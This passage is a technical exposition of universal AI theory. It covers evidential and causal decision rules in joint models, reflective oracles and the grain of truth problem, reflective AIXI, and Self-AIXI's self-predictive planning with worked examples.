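With these payoffs, an evidential agent cooperates once this weight exceeds 1/2. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1/4, $m_1$ is 1/2 and $m_2$ is 3/10. Matching moves favour the copy hypothesis, so the weight rises from 0.25 to 0.40 after one round and 0.53 after two. The twins therefore defect twice and cooperate from the third round on. If a third or more of the prior probability belonged to policies that always defect against a defector, the weight would never pass 1/2 and the twins would defect forever.

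A dualistic agent can reach the same result for a different reason. Meulemans and colleagues give it the hypothesis that the environment copies its action, again with prior weight $\alpha$, alongside hypotheses in which the other player acts independently. After $k$ mutual defections, the copying hypothesis has the same weight as in the earlier case, so the agent starts to cooperate at the same point. It believes that its cooperation causes the other player's, which is false because the other player is a separate agent who moves at the same time.

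Meulemans and colleagues think a large $\alpha$ is easier to defend for the evidential agent, since a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents of similar complexity. They call the copying environment ad hoc, but it also has a very short description, and Wyeth and Hutter used it as their simplest possible environment. An agent with a universal prior would therefore give it considerable weight. Similar agents can thus cooperate either by following the evidential rule or by believing they are in the copying environment, but the second way requires a false belief about causes.

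Besides these gains from cooperation, Meulemans and colleagues give a practical reason for preferring the action-evidential rule. Current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities from data and do not easily allow causal interventions, so their predictions are evidential by default.

### Ortega's intervention posterior

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, considers the same feature of these models a defect that needs correcting. Ortega also starts from a universal mixture over programs that generate whole histories. Each program writes a stream of symbols without distinguishing actions from observations. An interface determines who writes which part of the stream, and what the agent writes counts as an action. Rewards are observations with no special status.

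The agent's beliefs follow from a single principle, that its own actions are interventions. As with any universe, the probability of a history under a program $\lambda$ is a product of action factors $\lambda(a_k\mid h_{k-1})$ and percept factors $\lambda(e_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k)$. When the agent imposes its actions, Ortega replaces each action factor with a rule that gives probability 1 to the action actually taken. Only the percept factors remain. Applying Bayes' rule to what is left gives the intervention posterior, where the hat marks the actions in the history as interventions:

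$$w(\lambda\mid \hat h_t)=\frac{w_\lambda\prod_{k=1}^{t}\lambda(e_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k)}{\sum_{\lambda'}w_{\lambda'}\prod_{k=1}^{t}\lambda'(e_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k)}$$

Taking an action leaves these weights unchanged. To predict the next percept, the agent uses them to average $\lambda(e_{t+1}\mid h_t a_{t+1})$ over the programs. This is the stricter causal rule, and the weights have the same form as those in Wyeth and Hutter's mixture of extracted environments. Ortega's class of programs is somewhat narrower than theirs, because each program's step-by-step probabilities, not just its probabilities of whole histories, must be approximable from below.

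The agent's behaviour comes from the action factors that the posterior left out. It chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid\hat h_t)\,\lambda(a\mid h_t)$$

The agent can draw one program at random from its posterior and do what that program would do next. It doesn't compare expected rewards, and Ortega says the results are not about maximizing reward and do not guarantee safety.

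Ortega argues for this posterior mainly by considering two programs that make the same predictions about how the world responds to every action but differ in how they act, so no percept can distinguish them. If the agent updated on its own actions, its beliefs would still drift towards whichever program happened to predict those actions better. Suppose one program outputs 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent samples its actions from the mixture. The first output is 1 with probability 0.5. If it is 1, the first program's weight rises to 0.9 and the next output is 1 with probability 0.82. The agent soon settles by chance into acting like one of the programs, without having learned anything about the world. Ortega calls this "learning from one's own actions".

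This is a serious problem for an agent that takes its actions from its posterior, but it would not affect an agent that plans for reward. The two programs make identical predictions about percepts, so drift between them does not change the planner's plans. Showing that updating on actions can harm a planner requires hypotheses that couple the agent's policy to its environment, as Zero and One do.

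### When an agent misleads itself

In a version of the example without the cost, an evidential agent that looks one step ahead acts for a hundred steps in a world where rewards arrive only one time in ten. It always outputs 1, because that always looks better to it than outputting 0. Each output of 1 multiplies the odds of One against Zero by 9. A missing reward then divides the odds by 9, which only cancels the effect of the output, while a reward multiplies them by 9 again.

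The odds on One can therefore never fall. After a hundred steps with ten rewards, they are $81^{10}$ to 1, or more than $10^{19}$ to 1. The agent is almost certain that rewards arrive nine times in ten, even though it was rewarded on only one step in ten. With percept-only updating, the same experience gives odds of $9^{80}$ to 1 on Zero, and the agent correctly expects few rewards.

Everitt and colleagues' causal rule still allows this kind of error because it counts past actions as evidence. With the cost restored, an agent using the rule outputs 0 every time. In a world where rewards arrive nine times in ten, it would become convinced that it was in Zero, although its choices would still be right.

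The evidential agent goes wrong because neither hypothesis describes the actual history, in which the output is always 1 and the reward is rare. If the class also contained a universe with frequent outputs of 1 and rare rewards, even at a prior weight of one in a thousand, that universe would overtake One within the hundred steps by a factor of about $10^{73}$. The grain of truth that an evidential agent needs has to cover the agent's behaviour as well as the world's. Percept-only updating needs a hypothesis that gets the percepts right regardless of where the actions came from, so it keeps AIXI's guarantee.

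Ortega's method for choosing actions does less well on the example. His agent starts by outputting 1 half the time. After one reward, the weight of One is 0.9 and the agent outputs 1 with probability 0.82. In a world with frequent rewards, this probability approaches 0.9, and the agent loses 0.1 on nine steps out of ten for no benefit, because the program that best predicts the rewards also tends to output 1. The agent's experience cannot correct this, since its own actions are not evidence. Ortega calls this an identifiability problem and handles it with an interface that sometimes lets the world supply the action, which also yields a guarantee about imitation.

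In the twin case, let Zero and One again describe the other player's moves. An agent that plans for reward with the intervention posterior expects the twin to cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever it does, so it defects. An agent that samples its actions cooperates with probability 0.5 in the first round. If the other player cooperates in that round, the agent cooperates in the next with probability 0.82. Two such agents, sampling independently, tend to drift into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on the early rounds. Each follows the moves it sees the other make, without treating its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

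### Where the link comes from

Suppose a coin toss places the agent in a world with frequent rewards or one with rare rewards. The agent then plans a single output, and output 1 reduces its reward by 0.1. The evidential agent outputs 1 and gets 0.4 on average, while the causal agent outputs 0 and gets 0.5. Against a twin, the evidential agent gets 2 and the causal agent gets 1. Each case seems designed to favor the rule that does better in it.

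In the coin-toss case, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the agent's output describe a process that planning has replaced. The agent outputs 1 in both worlds, so its output is not evidence of which world it is in. Between twins, the moves remain correlated under planning because the same computation produces both, so any change in how one twin reasons is also a change in how the other reasons. A universe in a joint model is only a probability distribution over histories. It includes the correlation between actions and percepts, but not whether that correlation would persist if the agent chose differently.

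Everitt and colleagues make a related point about an agent playing against its own source code. The two moves are connected logically rather than causally, so the connection does not appear in their causal graphs, and they conclude that neither of their kinds of agent is fully part of its world. Functional decision theory, which MacDermott and colleagues list as a third contender, is meant to capture such connections. An agent using it considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain output everywhere it runs. Meulemans and colleagues leave the theory aside because it is hard to formalize for an agent that acts repeatedly.

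For a one-off decision, the case for the evidential rule is only as good as the agent's prior beliefs about how its reasoning is connected to the world. Over many decisions, experience can correct those beliefs, provided one of the agent's hypotheses describes how it actually chooses. Joint AIXI with its ordinary universal mixture probably has no such hypothesis, because its planning is harder to compute than any hypothesis in that mixture.

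## Can the agent's own program be among its hypotheses?

A joint model contains a grain of truth only if one of its hypotheses generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. This requirement is circular. The agent chooses its actions by reasoning over its whole class of hypotheses, so a hypothesis that generates those actions must reproduce reasoning about a class that includes the hypothesis itself.

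The same circularity arises in game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if players in an endlessly repeated game each give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, they come to play close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. But each player chooses a best reply to their own beliefs, so those beliefs have to include the others' best replies to beliefs of the same kind. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that meets this condition.

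### Adding the agent changes the agent

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of strategies that works in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Against such an opponent, cooperating after a defection gains nothing, so the player only has to choose when to defect first. The best reply is therefore another strategy in the class, whatever the player's prior.

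The class can be extended with tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who has seen a defection may then do well to try cooperating again, in case the opponent responds in kind, but no strategy in the class does that. Adding the new best reply to the class gives both players another possibility to allow for, which can change the best reply again. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

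A diagonal argument shows that a predictor that mixes all computable hypotheses is not itself computable, so it cannot be one of them. Suppose some program computed the predictions of a mixture that gives every computable sequence a positive weight. A second program could run this predictor at each step and print whichever bit has the lower predicted probability. The resulting sequence is computable, so it has some weight $w$ in the mixture. The mixture gives each of its bits a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first $n$ bits at most $2^{-n}$. By dominance, it must also give them at least $w$. These bounds contradict each other once $2^{-n}$ is less than $w$. If $w$ is 1/1000, this happens at the tenth bit, because $2^{-10}$ is 1/1024. So no such program exists, and no computable universe can contain the predictor.

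More computing power doesn't help by itself. A machine with a halting oracle can compute Solomonoff's predictions to any desired accuracy, but the oracle decides halting only for ordinary programs, and the predictor is now a program with an oracle. If the hypotheses can use the oracle too, predicting with them requires a stronger one. Admitting every possible strategy as a hypothesis also fails, because there are uncountably many and no mixture can give each a positive weight.

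Meulemans and colleagues state three requirements for a solution for joint models. The class should contain every computable universe. It should also contain every universe that consists of a computable environment and agents that plan with a mixture over that same class. It should contain as few other incomputable universes as possible.

### An oracle that can answer at random

The solution came from a problem about two players who know each other's source code. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other in this game. If one program is certain to show heads, its opponent can exploit that, so the first program would do better to show tails. If each program tries to simulate the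 other, neither finishes.

Their solution is an oracle that answers questions about programs that can call the same oracle. A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$, and it means "given $x$, does $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" Writing $T^O$ for the program running with access to the oracle $O$, the oracle is reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every query:

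$$P(T^O(x)=1)>p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$P(T^O(x)=0)>1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

If the program outputs 1 with probability exactly $p$, neither condition applies. The oracle may answer 0 or 1 at random, with any fixed probability.

This freedom removes the usual paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. It can make this query because a standard construction gives a program access to its own source code. If the oracle returns 1 with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

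- If $q$ is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, which makes $q$ equal to 1.
- If $q$ is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, which makes $q$ equal to 0.
- If $q$ is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The threshold matches the true probability, so the oracle is free to answer at random, and nothing contradicts anything.

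The oracle's random answer can be biased. If the same program used the threshold 0.3, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7 so that the program would output 1 with probability 0.3.

It is easy to find oracle answers that work for one such program, but the oracle's answers have to work for all programs at once, including programs that query it about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible with a fixed-point argument. They define two infinite lists, one with the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query and one with each program's probability of outputting 1. A correction rule replaces each answer probability with one that the two conditions permit, and each program's probability with the one implied by its next step of computation. When a program's probability is exactly at the threshold, the rule permits every answer probability from 0 to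 1, so the permitted answers don't jump from "always 0" to "always 1". An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the rule can leave some pair of lists unchanged. That pair describes a reflective oracle, although the proof gives no way to find it.

### Programs that never finish

Solomonoff's mixture loses probability to programs that run forever, and a reflective oracle assigns this missing probability to outputs. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. When asked whether the probability of a 1 exceeds a given threshold, the oracle must answer 1 (yes) if the threshold is below 0.3 and 0 (no) if it is above 0.5. For thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5, it may give either answer.

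*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly stricter definition, in which the oracle's answers switch from 1 to 0 at a single point. If that point is 0.4, the oracle treats the program as outputting 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. Another program can locate the switch by querying the oracle in a binary search. The oracle thus completes every semimeasure into a proper probability distribution.

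Leike and colleagues prove that the oracle can't be used to decide which programs halt. An answer of 1 may mean that the program outputs 1, or that it runs forever and the oracle returns 1 anyway.

### Reflective AIXI

An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be their expected values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

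$$\tfrac12\,[\,V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\,]$$

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the answer is 1 and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is fine. The agent never has to establish that two values are exactly equal, which was one of the things that made exact AIXI so hard to compute.

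In matching pennies, these random answers supply the players' randomness. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way play a Nash equilibrium of any one-shot game. Each agent uses a causal rule, comparing what the world program would produce if the agent's output were replaced by one action or the other. The other players need no special status because they are parts of that program.

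*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) extends the idea to learning. Its hypotheses are programs that read the history so far, call the oracle, and output the next bit. The predictor draws a hypothesis from the prior, keeps it with a probability equal to its chance of producing the history so far, and otherwise draws again. It then outputs the next bit of the hypothesis it kept. This procedure needs only the oracle, so the predictor is a program of the same kind as its hypotheses. A world that always outputs the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability is now an ordinary hypothesis. In that world the predictor learns to give each bit a probability of 1/2, which is correct because the oracle's random answers now decide the bits. Reflective AIXI plans with a mixture over such environments, some of which contain other reflective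 AIXIs.

The drawing method requires weights that a program can compute to any chosen precision. The usual simplicity weights can only be approximated from below, which causes trouble because each prediction is a ratio. Leike and colleagues, and later Wyeth and colleagues, deal with this by letting the mixture program $Q$ consult the oracle about itself. Given a history $h$, it outputs the next bit $b$ with probability

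$$\lambda_Q(b\mid h)=\frac{\sum_T w_T\,\bar\lambda_T(hb)}{\bar\lambda_Q(h)}$$

where the bar marks probabilities that the oracle has completed. $Q$ approximates the numerator from below. It gets the denominator from queries about its own predictions for the history so far, without ever simulating itself. Completion never lowers a probability, so

$$\bar\lambda_Q(hb)\;\ge\;\bar\lambda_Q(h)\,\lambda_Q(b\mid h)\;=\;\sum_T w_T\,\bar\lambda_T(hb)$$

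The completed $Q$ therefore dominates every hypothesis in the class and also belongs to the class. An agent that plans with $Q$ and breaks ties through the oracle is also a program with access to the oracle, so adding such agents to the world no longer puts the world outside the class.

### Searching for an oracle

Leike and colleagues showed that there is a limit computable reflective oracle. Their algorithm numbers all the queries. At level $k$ it considers candidate oracles that cover only the first $k$ queries, with answer probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. There are finitely many candidates at each level, and the algorithm tests a candidate by running the programs in its queries for $k$ steps and checking the two conditions. If a candidate passes, the algorithm looks for a refinement at level $k+1$ that also passes, and backtracks if there is none.

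The search never runs out of candidates, because a true reflective oracle exists and its rounded versions pass at every level. The algorithm can revise its choice at each level only finitely often, so each answer eventually stops changing, although nobody can tell when it has.

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI as originally defined is not limit computable. Reflective AIXI with this oracle is limit computable, even though it can reason about agents as powerful as itself. Its class of environments includes every environment that an ordinary program can compute to any chosen precision, and all environments in the class are limit computable.

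Having a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play. Leike and colleagues describe two reflective agents playing matching pennies without knowing the game. One repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. The second could do much better by adapting, but with a suitable prior, each agent can believe that any departure from its routine leads to zero reward forever, so neither ever tests this. Both agents correctly predict what happens, but they never reach an equilibrium.

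Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment from its current beliefs, acts optimally in that environment for a while, and then draws again. These agents explore enough that, in any computable game, the probability that each is playing nearly a best reply tends to one. Wyeth and colleagues later proved that players don't need this exploration when they know the game, the same round repeats forever, and everyone sees all the moves. They also corrected the 2016 paper's claim that players in this case must know the others are Bayesian.

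### The whole history as an oracle program

Meulemans and colleagues apply this construction to joint models. Each hypothesis is now an oracle program that generates both actions and percepts as strings of bits. The mixture belongs to the class, as before. Oracle programs can implement both an agent that plans with the mixture and any computable environment. An oracle program can also alternate between the two, so this combined program is one of the agent's hypotheses.

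The agent therefore has the grain of truth that joint AIXI probably lacks. Its predictions of its own actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities, including in stochastic environments. The action sequences that can disrupt joint AIXI's learning cannot disrupt this agent's, because its hypothesis class contains the process that produces its actions.

As with reflective AIXI, the guarantee covers only what actually happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there is a set of beliefs that makes those policies optimal and that the evidence never contradicts. An agent can therefore model itself accurately and still be badly wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

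### Dualism as a bias

The joint mixture and the independent one also agree up to a constant factor because of the oracle. Let $\rho$ be the universal mixture over whole histories, $\xi$ the one over environments and $\zeta$ the one over policies, all built from programs with the same oracle. Combining $\xi$ and $\zeta$ gives the independent mixture $\xi^\zeta$, the kind Self-AIXI uses.

Wyeth shows that $\rho$ and $\xi^\zeta$ are each at least a constant multiple of the other. A program can use $\zeta$ for every action and $\xi$ for every percept, so $\xi^\zeta$ is one of the universes in $\rho$, which gives $\rho \ge c_1\,\xi^\zeta$ for some constant $c_1$. The oracle also lets a program compute the percept predictions of $\rho$ separately. These form one of the environments in $\xi$, so $\xi$ is at least $c_2$ times them. Similarly, the action predictions of $\rho$ form one of the policies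 in $\zeta$, so $\zeta$ is at least $c_3$ times them. Multiplying these two bounds gives $\xi^\zeta \ge c_2c_3\,\rho$.

Without the oracle, the second step has no proof, because the percept part of an ordinary universe may fall outside AIXI's class.

Suppose, for example, that $c_2$ and $c_3$ are each $2^{-50}$. The independent mixture then assigns every history at least $2^{-100}$ times the probability that the joint mixture assigns it. Its total log loss therefore exceeds the joint mixture's by at most 100 bits, which over a million steps averages at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per step.

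In the example of the universes Zero and One, an agent with independent beliefs initially sees no connection between its output and the reward. But its universal mixture $\xi$ also contains an environment that predicts percepts exactly as a coupled mixture would, so that each action changes the forecast. If the agent's actions keep being informative, that environment gains weight. An agent with a joint model can likewise learn that its actions are uninformative. Wyeth calls the difference between the two agents epistemic rather than ontological.

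Another theorem by Meulemans and colleagues may seem to imply the opposite. They prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes is always coupled and that the coupling has no upper limit, so for any number of bits $s$, some policy and environment are coupled by more than $s$ bits. This is possible because a policy and an environment can share most of their code. If each takes 1,000 bits to describe separately but they share nearly all of their code, the universe that contains both takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe instead of 2,000.

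The two results are compatible because this theorem is about the weights of single universes, while Wyeth's comparison is about whole mixtures. A dualistic prior may undervalue one pair of similar programs by a thousand bits, but it can make up most of that difference through an environment that copies the joint mixture's percept predictions and a policy that copies its action predictions. The loss in predicting the history is therefore at most the constant.

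But a constant of this size hardly restricts any single prediction. One mixture may give a percept probability 0.9 where the other gives it 0.1. If the true universe is in the class, the two mixtures must eventually agree about the history that unfolds, but they can disagree forever about actions the agent never takes. In a single round against a twin, the agent has no time to learn, so its initial bias may determine whether it cooperates. Dualism is "just" a bias in the sense that enough relevant experience can overcome it.

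### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues object to how reflective oracles treat programs that run forever. The oracle assigns such a program's missing probability to 0 or 1 in a way unrelated to simplicity, and this assignment affects the mixture. They therefore propose an oracle that answers questions only about the agent's own predictive mixture, $\rho$. Each query tests whether $\rho(b\mid h)$ is greater than $p$ for a given bit $b$, history $h$ and threshold $p$. Here $\rho$, which they call a reflective universal inductor, is a universal mixture over programs that can call this same oracle.

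The oracle's definition is again circular, because its answers determine how every program behaves, the programs' behaviour determines the mixture, and the mixture determines which answers are right. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every lower semicomputable prior that gives all the programs some weight, there is at least one oracle whose answers are right for the mixture they produce. As before, the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold.

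Their proof needs a limit on how often programs call the oracle. Without one, a program could repeat a query until the answer is 1, and then print 1. If the oracle gives that answer with any positive probability, the program is certain to print 1 eventually, but if the probability is zero, it never prints anything. So a tiny change in the oracle can change the program's behaviour completely, whereas fixed-point arguments need small changes to have small effects. A reflective oracle can remove this jump by treating the endless run as an output of 1, but an inductor that leaves missing probability out of its mixture cannot. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require each program to compute, before each bit and without consulting the oracle, how many queries it may make for that bit.

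| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | the output of any program with the oracle | the prediction of one universal mixture |
| Probability lost to endless runs | reassigned to 0 or 1 | left out of the mixture |
| Priors | agents may have different ones | all agents share one |
| Queries per output bit | unlimited | limited in advance |
| Planning inside the class | exact, over an infinite horizon | approximate, over a finite horizon |
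| Uniqueness | many oracles exist | unknown |

Ten queries determine a prediction to within about a thousandth, but finding its exact value can take infinitely many. Because its queries are limited, an agent with this oracle plans a finite number of steps ahead and tolerates a small error. It can lengthen the horizon and shrink the error over time, and a universe containing such agents still belongs to the class.

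Keeping the missing probability also provides a way to represent death. Meulemans and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. Reflective oracles and normalization both eliminate the missing probability, so they also remove this way of representing death.

Meulemans and colleagues consider the inductor the more natural picture for practical comparison. A trained model that predicts both actions and percepts is more like an inductor that a system can query than a device that answers questions about arbitrary programs.

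### The price of the oracle

These constructions don't limit computation. An agent with either oracle can mix over infinitely many programs at every step. The limit computable version doesn't change this much, since the search for it doesn't show how wrong its current answers are. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor noted in 2015 that the real world contains no reflective oracles.

The oracle also determines outcomes that the agents' programs leave open. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then output the oracle's answer. One reflective oracle always answers 1, another always answers 0, and a third tosses a fair coin, and all three are consistent.

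The choice of oracle also affects how agents act together. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each gets a reward of 1 if both keep left or both keep right. With one oracle they both keep left, with another they both keep right, and with a third each chooses at random and they succeed half the time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle produces it. If the two drivers used different oracles, one could confidently keep left while the other confidently kept right.

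The convergence results for several agents therefore assume that all the agents consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They consider it more sensible for an agent that predicts itself, because the agent can use one oracle to model both itself and the world. The actual environment must be in the class, but it need not use the oracle.

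The oracle has even more influence in matching pennies, where rational players randomize only if both actions have exactly the same value to them. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that changing the rewards by tiny random amounts destroys such ties, and the players then fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that this argument doesn't apply to their agents. Each player's mixture includes many programs that never finish, and the oracle decides how to complete them. This gives it enough influence to make the two values exactly equal. The players' beliefs thus depend on arbitrary choices by the oracle that make those beliefs consistent with each other.

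An oracle can even contain outside information. The two conditions don't restrict how it completes a program that never outputs anything, so its answers about that program on successive inputs could encode any infinite sequence. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, and that not all reflective oracles are limit computable. Choosing an oracle is therefore a bit like choosing a universal computer for Solomonoff's prior, except that changing the computer only changes the hypotheses' weights, while changing the oracle also changes which hypotheses are included.

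A physical agent has to predict others of its own kind without this help. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor expected that real systems would have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, such as the output of another program they don't have time to run.

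## Can an agent plan while predicting its own actions?

AIXI works out the best action for every possible future history, so it doesn't need to predict its own behaviour. An agent that plans fully with a joint model does predict its own actions, but it ignores those predictions when planning. An agent could instead choose only its current action, assuming it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts.

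### Self-AIXI

DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero already do something similar. They search ahead before each move, then train a neural network to predict the moves that the search selects. The network guides later searches, so they build on earlier planning. AIXI searches through every possible future again after each percept and reuses nothing from the previous search. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) introduced Self-AIXI to give the training method a theoretical basis.

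Self-AIXI has a mixture $\xi$ over environments, which it updates on percepts, and a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it updates on its own actions. It chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$$

Here $Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then acts as $\zeta$ predicts, in a world that responds as $\xi$ predicts. A reward $k$ steps later counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below one. The total is scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a total of 1.

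The formula has a single "max", whereas AIXI's has one for every future step. It still accounts for the whole future because $\zeta$ predicts the later actions. The chosen action is worth at least as much as the behaviour $\zeta$ predicts, since the best option is never worse than the average. The agent then updates $\zeta$ on the action it took, so the next predictions include some of the improvement, and the next choice improves on them.

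### What the convergence proof assumes

Catt and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI in every environment in the class, when values are calculated using $\xi$. On the histories that Self-AIXI produces, the expected difference between its value and the best achievable value tends to zero. Extending this result to rewards in the true environment also requires $\xi$'s predictions of what would happen if AIXI's policy took over to become accurate.

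The first assumption is that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues give no example of such a class, but the oracles that let an agent include its own program among its hypotheses provide one. Under this assumption, the policy mixture $\zeta$ comes to predict the agent's behaviour, after which changing only the current action gains almost nothing over acting as $\zeta$ predicts.

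However, a policy that no single change would improve can still be far from the best one. The second assumption rules this out. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the shortfall after history $h$, meaning the best achievable value minus the value of the behaviour the agent predicts for itself. Catt and colleagues call a policy "sensible off-policy" (Wyeth writes "reasonable off-policy") if, from some time on,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac1\gamma$$

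The left side is the largest expected shortfall that any action can lead to. The right side uses the expected shortfall after the actions the policy takes. The condition therefore requires that unusual actions not lead to situations where the agent's predicted behaviour falls much further short of the best than it does on its usual path.

Suppose changing one action gains less than $\beta$ on average. Then the expected shortfall now is at most $\beta$ plus $\gamma(1+\alpha)$ times the expected shortfall one step later. Applying this bound repeatedly gives a total below $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$, which goes to zero as $\beta$ does. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the bound is about $18\beta$.

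Catt and colleagues conjectured that their agent meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth calls the condition "inscrutable" and says it essentially assumes the conclusion.

### Five small games

Catt and colleagues also tested self-prediction in an existing approximation of AIXI. The program predicts percepts with context tree weighting, a fast method for mixing many models of how the next symbol depends on recent ones. Before each action, it simulates 500 possible futures. The original version chooses the later actions in each simulation at random, while the new version uses context tree weighting to predict which actions it would take.

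Each version ran once in each game, for 10,000 steps. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000.

| Game | Random later actions | Self-predicted later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Catt and colleagues report no significant difference in the first two games and a clear advantage for self-prediction in the other three. The original version can also reach optimal play, but it needs more data and computation.

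The results support the practical idea that a self-model makes search more efficient. They provide little evidence for or against the convergence theorem, because both versions still searched many steps ahead. Unlike Self-AIXI, which has no built-in random exploration, both also acted at random with a probability that started at 20% and slowly declined, or about 200 random actions per run.

### From one step to many

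Meulemans and colleagues adapt the idea to joint models. Their one-step planner uses a single mixture $\rho$ to predict both its percepts and its later actions. It picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q^1_\rho(h,a)=\sum_e\rho(e\mid ha)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma V_\rho(hae)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward in percept $e$, and $V_\rho$ is the expected value of letting the joint model run on, with the agent's actions and the world's responses both as predicted. Unlike Self-AIXI, this planner can have coupled beliefs about itself and its environment.

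A $k$-step planner chooses $k$ actions itself before it hands over to the self-model:

$$Q^k_\rho(h,a)=\sum_e\rho(e\mid ha)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{k-1}_\rho(hae,a')\big]$$

The self-model predicts how the agent will act after it has learned more, so the planner accounts for the agent's future improvement. If the world contains other learners, the joint model can forecast their improvement too.

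Meulemans and colleagues give an informal argument that such an agent ends up planning ahead without limit. At first it plans $k$ steps ahead. Its self-model learns from experience to predict the actions of a $k$-step planner, so the value the agent assigns to the situation after its own $k$ steps already reflects $k$ further steps of planning. The agent then in effect plans $2k$ steps ahead, its self-model learns to predict that behaviour, and so on. Their theorem for this result needs a version of the "sensible off-policy" condition, because the self-model learns only from histories that occur, while a plan depends on what the agent would do in situations it may never have been in.

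### Sink or swim

Wyeth illustrates the difficulty with an example credited to the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink and drown, which would be much worse than staying put. The best policy is to jump in and swim.

Suppose an agent can stay on its island, which is worth 0.6, or jump into the water. If it then swims, it reaches another island worth 1. Otherwise it drowns, which is worth 0. Ignoring the time the jump takes, jumping is worth $p$, the probability the agent's self-model gives to swimming after a jump. An agent with no idea what it would do sets $p$ at 1/2, so it stays, and staying gives it no example of how it behaves in the water. AIXI would jump at once, because it also plans to take the best action at the second step, which is to swim.

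If staying were worth only 0.4, the same undecided agent would jump. In the water it would compare swimming with sinking, choose to swim, and learn that it swims. Repeated improvement therefore works when the self-model is optimistic enough that the agent tries the action.

The example also breaks the "sensible off-policy" condition. While the agent stays on the island, its shortfall is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. After a jump, its predicted behaviour would be worth 0.5 when 1 is achievable, so the shortfall would be 0.5. The ratio of the second shortfall to the first is 1.25, but with $\gamma=0.9$ the condition requires it to be less than 1.12.

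Any Bayesian agent may avoid an action because it believes the action could lead to an inescapable trap. Wyeth finds this failure more jarring here because the agent is uncertain about itself, and a designer could have removed that uncertainty by making the agent plan further ahead.

### Going up forever

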